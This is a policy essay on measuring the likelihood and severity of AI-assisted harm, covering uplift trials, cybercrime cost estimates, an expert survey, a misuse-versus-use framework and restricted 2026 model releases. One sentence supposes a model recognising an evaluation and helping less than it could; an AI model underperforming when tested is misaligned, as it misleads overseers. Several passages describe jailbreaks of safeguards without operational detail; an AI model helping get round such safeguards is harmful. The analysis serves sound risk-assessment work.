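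Severity thresholds exclude harms that are frequent but individually small. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 each. If an AI system doubled the number of these crimes without changing their size, it would add $16.6 billion of losses a year. Under California's definition, none of the typical crimes would count towards a catastrophic risk, because the $1 billion in losses has to come from one incident. A regulator who multiplied severity by likelihood would treat the same increase as worse than a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a single $100 billion attack, which has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Companies have other policies against fraud, but the frameworks with the strongest safeguards focus on other risks.

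The case for using capability is that companies can test it now. A company can give a model a set of hacking tasks and see how many it completes, whereas any figure for the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be largely guesswork. If the company based its decision on a guess of 1 in 100,000 and the truth was 1 in 100, a dangerous release would look safe. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed safety arguments applies more strongly here than to the collider, because the physics was much better understood.

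Crossing a capability threshold also usually triggers safeguards rather than stopping a release, so setting the threshold too low does less harm than a mistaken ban would. The safeguards are still a burden; Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required. Accepting burdens like that without a good estimate of likelihood seems reasonable when thousands of people could die.

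But a capability test doesn't measure how many people would try to do harm. In the example of ten groups attempting an attack, a model reached the limit when it made each group 11 times as likely to succeed. If 100 groups were trying, a model would reach the same limit by doubling each group's chance. A company that assumed ten groups when there were 100 would therefore set its threshold more than five times too high, and its test results wouldn't reveal the error.

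A threshold based on capability alone can also be too strict. It may block useful work while preventing very little harm if almost nobody with the relevant skills wants to make a particular weapon, or if hospitals and police have prepared for it. Koessler and colleagues raise this objection but recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

The number of attempts also depends on how a company releases its model. There will be fewer attackers among a hundred vetted laboratories than among the general public, and there may be more still if anyone can download and modify the model. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying their estimate of harm by a factor for the type of release. A company can therefore lower the expected harm by restricting access, even though the model's abilities and test results stay the same. Anterola and colleagues also note that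 a model could reach OpenAI's High level without yet crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

The missing information is how many people would try to cause each kind of harm, which better tests of the models would not reveal. Intelligence agencies have some idea of how many groups are trying to obtain biological weapons, and the police know something about how many criminals would attack a hospital's computers if they could. A regulator with access to both kinds of evidence could set a different capability threshold for each danger and revise it when the number of likely attackers changed.

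## How well can the likelihood of AI-assisted harm be estimated?

Intelligence agencies and the police may know roughly how many people want to carry out an attack. A regulator also needs to know how many more of them would succeed with help from an AI system. Researchers can measure some of that help in experiments, but for the rest they rely on crime statistics, expert opinion and a good deal of guesswork.

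### Uplift experiments

In an uplift experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only ordinary sources, such as search engines and textbooks, while the other can also use an AI system. The difference between the groups' results is the capability uplift. Researchers assign people randomly because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined, just as shooters who choose large-calibre guns may be.

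In January 2024 OpenAI published an early experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people plan biological threats. Fifty biology experts and 50 students answered questions about how to create such a threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

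OpenAI's experiment could have missed a real effect. With about 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. To detect half that difference as reliably, OpenAI would have needed four times as many people. The research organisation RAND ran a similar exercise at around the same time and, according to Anterola and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. AI models have improved so much since then that both results are now mainly of historical interest.

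Anthropic's later trials scored laboratory protocols that people produced with and without its models. With Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, the scores were 1.82 times as high as without AI. With Opus 4.5, from that November, they were 1.97 times as high, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. But evaluators judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful, and it made more critical errors.

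Anterola and colleagues warn that this rise and fall may be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. If each group had ten people, and individual scores typically varied by 40 percent of the group's average, the 95 percent confidence interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.8. That range is too wide to show which side of the threshold the model was on. AI models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so the dip may have occurred because the model recognised the trial and helped less than it could.

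Writing a good protocol is also easier than carrying one out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. When the researchers pooled the results of the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial found no clear evidence that AI helped, but it can't rule out that AI more than doubled a novice's chances on a typical task. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

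### What the experiments leave out

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) review earlier uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticize their small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. They recommend also testing the AI system alone to see whether the people contributed anything. If the AI does as well alone as with a person, the user's skill hardly matters, and far more people could make a serious attempt.

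Uplift also depends on conditions that a short trial may not reproduce. Participants might do better after weeks of practice with the model, or with a version adapted to the task. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to vary these conditions because a determined attacker would look for the best ones.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks. In their example, a task is a good enough substitute if its results explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. That is a low bar, since almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and the dangerous task may resemble the safe tasks less than they resemble each other.

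Their preferred measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If nobody succeeds without AI but somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people an entirely new ability and that the system needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, though, an infinite ratio could easily arise by chance. If 5 percent of people could do a task unaided, there is a 36 percent chance that all 20 members of a control group would fail.

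They also argue that researchers should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and they say that a finding of "no significant difference" should not count as evidence of safety. Their example of the smallest uplift that matters is a ratio of 5, which seems too high, because a trial designed around that figure could miss a model that tripled an attacker's chances.

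Large trials take months, and companies release new models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and running a full trial only as a spot check or when the prediction is worrying. This could save a lot of time, but somebody would first have to run enough good trials to work out how test scores relate to uplift.

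Even a perfect uplift experiment would estimate only one of the three factors in expected harm, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Adding up the harm from cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide evidence on the number of attempts, their success rate and the average harm per success. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and assign each a value for all three factors.

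They then estimate how many more attempts there would be if the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table shows five of the ten kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Success rate without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
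| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 50,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

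For phishing, 16 million extra attempts with a 12 percent success rate produce 1.92 million successes, which cost $10,000 each. The success rates in the last two rows fall because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would lead less skilled people to try these attacks, and that most of them would fail.

The added harm across all ten kinds of attack is about $68 billion a year. Cybercrime without AI could plausibly cost anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which puts the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

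Anterola and colleagues assume that the harm per successful attack stays fixed in this central case. The whole $68 billion therefore comes from an increase in likelihood, through more attempts and, for the more common attacks, a higher success rate. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If AI also made every existing attack 10 percent more damaging, for example by helping thieves find the most valuable files, that alone would add $50 billion a year.

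The total also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that letting anyone download and modify it would double the added harm, to about $136 billion. They estimate that filtering dangerous requests would instead reduce the harm to about $39 billion, and selling access only to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion.

### How much of the $68 billion is measured?

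Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative judgements. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline harm would total $500 billion, and they have no measurements of how well vetting or filters would keep criminals out.

Only one of the AI success rates comes from a test. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six of ten attempts, so Anterola and colleagues use a 60 percent success rate for attacks on large organisations. If the model had failed all ten attempts, their estimate would still be about $50 billion, because most of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes that the test didn't cover.

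Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 26 to 88 percent, which would put the total between $58 billion and $76 billion. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, and got 8.4 percent instead of 60. They don't resolve this discrepancy. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

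A larger problem is that the $68 billion covers only extra attempts and leaves out any help that AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. If AI raises the success rate of new phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, it may well do the same for the 80 million existing ones. For the six kinds of attack where AI raises success rates, applying the higher rates to existing attempts would add about $97 billion and bring the total to about $164 billion.

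On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the ways AI can help defenders, such as detecting phishing and repairing software. Anterola and colleagues think defences are most advanced against common crimes, which make up most of their total. If those defences prevented 75 percent of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That seems reasonable, since their total stays far above $1 billion under all these changes. The figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but that definition applies it to a single incident. They acknowledge that most of their total consists of small crimes that would never reach that threshold.

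The estimate is least reliable for the four most sophisticated kinds of attack, including the last two in the table, because the number of extra attempts and their chance of success are both guesses. These attacks contribute only about $0.25 billion of the $68 billion, but they matter most to anyone who gives severity extra weight. If a regulator squared the harm of each successful attack before adding up the results, these four kinds would account for about 63 percent of the total.

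### Why there is no figure for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to produce a numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful record of how many people attempt them, how often the attacks succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but nobody can check the estimates against what has happened.

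Experiments don't provide a reliable estimate either. AI models now do very well on written questions about biology, but their measured benefit to people attempting a whole process is small and uncertain. Anterola and colleagues explain this by dividing an attack into stages, some requiring mainly information and others practical skill or materials. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so if the practical stages are very difficult, someone who has all the information will still probably fail.

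Difficult practical stages limit the chance of harm, but better information can still raise it substantially. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting through the practical stages and a 5 percent chance of getting through the information stages. Perfect information would raise the overall chance from 0.05 percent to 1 percent, a twentyfold increase, but no higher. Anterola and colleagues also warn that automated laboratories and better design tools are making the practical stages easier, so the 1 percent limit may rise.

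One proposal for a usable threshold starts with experts estimating how much AI helps at each stage, with a range for each estimate. A simulation would then combine these into a range for the overall uplift. A model would cross the threshold if the high end of that range exceeded a limit set in advance and the model also helped with the practical stages. The second condition is included because models already do so well on the other stages. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates.

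### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Between September and November 2025, the researchers recruited 272 people who work on AI risk for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity only of risks they knew about.

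For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In the main scenario, companies and governments took no further measures aimed specifically at AI. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
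| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

This format avoids the main fault of a risk matrix, because experts don't have to choose a single cell. An expert who expects many small harms and a slight chance of disaster can put points at both ends of the scale.

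The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21 percent. The average severity for that risk was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, which implies an average of about 3.1, close to "substantial", for outcomes short of catastrophe. The experts thought the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks would fall to 12 percent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Even then, they expected five of the 24 risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and all of them to have at least a 5 percent chance.

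The definition of catastrophe behind these figures is much broader than mass death. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, explains that experts were to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and so does a global loss of privacy. The two figures in the table's bottom row also imply that $100,000 of losses is as bad as one death, compared with $20 million in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

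The question also doesn't specify whether the $100 billion has to come from one event. If losses can accumulate over the five years, an average of $20 billion a year is enough. At Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, public access to a single capable model would cause $100 billion in added harm in about 18 months, mostly through ordinary fraud. An expert who read the question that way should have given a much higher figure than 21 percent, while one who imagined a million deaths might have given a much lower one. The average doesn't show how many experts read it each way.

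The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted weapon, for example, could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about that chance, because they didn't ask about it.

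The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who work on AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than other AI researchers, and those who volunteer for a survey may be more worried still. Each expert also rated the risks in their own field, where they may be most alarmed. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The team chose specialists anyway because it thought telling 24 technical risks apart required expert knowledge.

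The confidence intervals only show how much the average estimate might change with a different group of similar experts. If the experts all share a bias, an interval such as the one for weapons and cyberattacks, which runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, could miss the true probability.

Five years without such a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. If they are right about weapons and cyberattacks, there is still a 79 percent chance that no catastrophe of this kind will happen by late 2030. If the true chance of one is only 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance of the same result.

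### Twice as many software flaws

Estimates of AI-assisted harm can be checked sooner for attacks on software, because these attacks happen often. Security researchers record new flaws in a public catalogue, and companies such as VulnCheck track which ones attackers exploit. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

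If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays constant, twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded so far in 2026. VulnCheck's actual count for 2026 is 1,363.

The true increase may be less than double. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws that it first saw attackers exploit in 2025, including many recorded in earlier years. If VulnCheck counted the 1,363 in the same way, the increase was about 54 percent with seven weeks of the year left, and the share would have fallen from 1.8 to 1.4 percent rather than held steady. Google tracks far fewer exploited flaws but found a similar rise. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google's average rose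 about 71 percent, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's view that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes some of the growth in recorded flaws to other causes, such as organisations clearing backlogs. Finding a flaw can also prevent harm if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it. But defenders have less time to do that, because the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

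The rise in exploited flaws fits Anterola and colleagues' assumption that AI increases the number of attacks, but it can't be used to check their $68 billion figure. Attackers might use one flaw once and another against ten thousand companies, and each would count as one exploited flaw. Some attackers may also have switched to new flaws without attacking more often.

The counts are also weak evidence of whether attacks are becoming more severe. Google found that disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were still only about 3 percent of the total. A high-risk flaw could do a lot of damage, but it may never have been used in an attack. Insurance claims and records of ransom payments would be better evidence, because they show what each attack cost. Anterola and colleagues want to replace their guesses with such records, and could then check whether harm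 per successful attack really stays fixed.

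## When is restricting an AI capability worth the cost?

An estimate of the harm from an AI model isn't enough to decide whether to restrict it, because a restriction also blocks people who would have used the model well. A filter that stops criminals from asking how to break into a bank's network may also stop the bank's engineers from testing the network's security.

Restricting an AI capability can prevent misuse but also block legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Misuse here means intentionally using AI to cause harm, so it excludes accidents. Both the benefits and the harms of a restriction can extend beyond the user. Shutting academics out of the best models makes it harder for anyone to learn those models' faults, while spam filters make email more useful to everybody. One study they cite estimated that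 people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in fighting it.

### Two ratios

Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging a restriction by two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm per misuse ÷ average value per use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares how much the restriction affects misuse and use:

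Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, not counting the cost of building and running it.

The paper's equation for the Targetedness Ratio divides the percentage fall in harm by the percentage fall in the value of use, but its verbal definition reverses the two. The reversal is probably a slip, because it would give the best-targeted restrictions the lowest scores, and the paper later describes a high ratio as desirable.

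Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times a year for legitimate purposes, and each use is worth 10 units. They also misuse it 100 times, and each misuse does 50,000 units of harm. The legitimate use is worth 10 million units and the misuse does 5 million units of harm, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. A filter that stops 80 percent of misuse and 2 percent of legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 40. The product of the two ratios is 20, so the harm the filter prevents (4 million units) is 20 times the legitimate value it blocks (200,000 units).

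The filter blocks 250 legitimate uses for every misuse it stops (20,000 to stop 80). Users would have good reason to complain that it nearly always blocks the wrong people. It is still worth having because each legitimate use it blocks is worth only 10 units.

A complete ban stops all misuse and all use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. In this example, it would destroy 10 million units of value to prevent 5 million units of harm. A ban makes sense only if the Value Ratio is above 1, as it probably was for DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them look naked. Anderljung and Hazell welcome reducing such a system's value to zero.

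Real filters can be much less accurate than the one in the example. OpenAI's 2023 tool for detecting AI-written text caught 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. If a filter blocked misuse and legitimate use at those respective rates, the first part of its Targetedness Ratio would be about 2.9. With a Value Ratio of 0.5, the harm it prevented would be only about 1.4 times the value it destroyed.

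The second part of the Targetedness Ratio depends on what people do after the filter stops them. A student who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model loses little. But if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model, the filter prevents hardly any harm, however accurately it identifies attackers.

### Does a very large harm need its own rule?

Both ratios leave out scale. A filter that stopped 0.8 percent of misuse and 0.02 percent of use would also have a Targetedness Ratio of 40, but it would prevent only a hundredth of the harm.

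For the same reason, the restriction with the highest ratio isn't always the best one. Suppose the company widens its filter to catch 90 percent of misuse and 6 percent of use. The product of the two ratios falls from 20 to 7.5. But the filter now prevents 4.5 million units of harm and destroys 600,000 units of value, so its net benefit rises from 3.8 to 3.9 million units. Widening the filter is worthwhile because it prevents an extra 500,000 units of harm and destroys only an extra 400,000 units of value.

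Anderljung and Hazell add that capability restrictions may be justified when the harm from misuse is large in absolute terms, even if the benefits of legitimate use are larger. This looks inconsistent with their Value Ratio equation, which already multiplies the number of misuses by their severity. A separate rule for large harms seems to count severity twice.

Their explanation is that large harms justify higher fixed costs. If the filter in the first example cost 10 million units to develop, it wouldn't be worth building, because its net benefit is 3.8 million units a year and it may be out of date by next year. If the model had 100 times as many uses and misuses, both ratios would be the same, but the filter's net benefit would be 380 million units a year, far more than the development cost.

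On that reading, the two parts of their view are consistent, and neither gives extra weight to severity. A million small frauds would justify the same spending as one disaster of the same total size. The two parts would conflict only if Anderljung and Hazell meant that a large enough harm could justify a restriction that destroys more value than it saves. Their wording allows that interpretation, but their example doesn't suggest it. In the example, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within hours a 2015 laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs online, rather than abandoning them, with a filter for highly toxic compounds and an approval process for researchers who need those results.

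The equation also has no separate term for likelihood, so likelihood has to be included in the number of misuses. This is easy for fraud, but for a rare disaster the number is an average well below one. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a single attack that causes 5 billion units of harm. The expected harm is 5 million units a year, so with the same legitimate use as before, the Value Ratio is again 0.5.

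| Yearly chance of the attack | Value Ratio | Result for a complete ban | Result for a filter with a Targetedness Ratio of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 |

A regulator considering a ban needs to know whether the chance of harm is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and for most AI risks nobody knows that. But the filter is worth having in all three cases. Broader restrictions therefore depend more on a good estimate of likelihood.

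### The restricted releases of 2026

In 2026 three companies kept powerful models, or parts of them, from the public, and the US government intervened in some of those releases.

| Model | Who restricted it | What most people couldn't do | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the US government | Use it at all | Some US organisations regained access from 26 June |
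| Claude Fable 5, by filters | Anthropic | Get its help with hacking and most of biology | Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August, and the cyber filter in the next version |
| Claude Fable 5, by government order | US government | Use it at all | Everyone could use it again on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Use it at all | General release began on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Use its strongest cyber tools | Release in stages from 3 September, without those tools |
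| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Use it at all | Google withheld it "for now" on 30 September |

Anthropic's restrictions began in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched two versions of a successor. It gave Mythos 5 to the same partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone.

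At the launch, Anthropic discussed the severity and likelihood of misuse but didn't estimate a probability. It said that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's skills to cause "serious damage", and that it expected attackers to try to get round the safeguards because there was money to be made. On attackers' chance of success, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

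Fable's filters are smaller AI systems that read each request and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. A novelist might never have noticed the filters, which intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. But Anthropic rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a virologist who had paid for Fable could hardly use it.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies the safeguards mostly by severity, since misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Dangerous requests can also look very much like ordinary research. For example, people who develop live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. On likelihood, the paper cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. It also says the realistic alternative was to hold back the whole model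 for weeks or months.

That comparison favours the broad filter, because rerouting biologists was a much smaller loss than making everybody wait. But in August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests it rerouted by about 85 percent. Another two months' work would therefore have avoided most of the original loss. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers gained less than people asking about their blood tests.

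Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first didn't tell users when this was happening. After a backlash, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make those limits visible. Anderljung and Hazell had observed that such measures, like speed cameras, often work best when people don't know the details, or even that they exist. Secrecy may help catch misuse, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful, because legitimate users who don't know they're getting worse help can't switch to another model or ask for an exemption.

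### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The company couldn't quickly check its customers' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

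The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic replied that such a finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

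Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same code.

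Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but there was some outside support for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that wasn't also present in other public models.

If they are right, the order was very badly targeted. An attacker who wanted those vulnerabilities could use another model and lose nothing. Legitimate users could switch too, but for nearly three weeks they lost everything Fable did better than its rivals, from programming to reading scientific charts. On average, the order had almost no effect on misuse, so its Targetedness Ratio was also close to zero.

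The government may have worried about more than the reported technique. One successful jailbreak suggests there might be others, and Anthropic said somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. If officials thought Fable could give the public most of what Mythos could do, a short suspension while they checked was reasonable. But they could have checked before the launch, when doing so would not have disrupted anyone's work, and Anthropic says the government had taken part in testing the safeguards.

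The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then some US organisations already had Mythos 5 back. It was the more dangerous version, but only vetted defenders could use it.

Fable returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only ordinary defensive work, so the filter hindered users while preventing almost no harm. The next version reversed much of this. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them, and that the cyber filters intervene about 60 percent less often per session in the company's programming tool. Mythos 5.1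 was still available only to some US organisations.

The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common standard for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack it helps with.
- How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- How easily other people can find the technique.

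Anthropic calls this a severity framework, but the last two criteria mainly measure likelihood, because a jailbreak that anyone can find and use will lead to more attacks. A combined score could give the same rating to a devastating technique known to one researcher and a mild one posted on a public forum. The company should fix the devastating technique quietly before it leaks. The mild one is already public, so the company has to decide whether a fix is worth the extra false alarms.

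### Sol, Astra and Argon

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, released it only to about 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rates the model below the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said such tests can't cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for releasing it in stages. It also complained that the limited access kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and said it shouldn't become the norm.

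The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release began on 9 July, after the government approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Most people therefore waited 13 days. They could still use GPT-5.5, so they missed only whatever Sol did better. That delay was worth accepting if the review had a fair chance of finding a serious fault. It would be much harder to justify if every release took months.

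OpenAI restricted its next major model, Astra, more narrowly, although Astra was more dangerous. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it slowed the release to add safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. During testing, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and combined them.

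Two days later the company released the model anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, with much stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. Users could ask Astra to review code for security, but not to create exploits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that trusted users would eventually be allowed to do more.

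OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company also accepted that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security weaknesses. A restriction on cyber tools can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. If a hospital's engineers can't get Astra's help and an attacker using another model breaks in, the resulting loss belongs with the blocked uses in the Targetedness Ratio.

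Sol, which was below OpenAI's threshold, was closed to nearly everyone for 13 days, while Astra, which was above it, was on its way to ordinary customers within days of OpenAI confirming its rating. The ratings don't explain this difference. OpenAI had spent several weeks building safeguards for Astra, whereas the government had asked for the limits on Sol while it was still working out how to review models.

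AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. This is the least targeted option. Suppose the people who do get such a model would have accounted for 10 percent of its legitimate value and 1 percent of the harm from misuse. Keeping everyone else out then prevents 99 percent of the harm but loses 90 percent of the value, which gives a Targetedness Ratio of 1.1 (99 divided by 90). That is worth doing only if the harm would otherwise be at least 91 percent as large as the value. Withholding a whole model is easier to defend as a way to gain time to build a filter than as a lasting policy.

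### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely much less on limiting access to AI and should build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce, and a society that depends on them is badly exposed when they fail. The limits also concentrate AI in a few companies.

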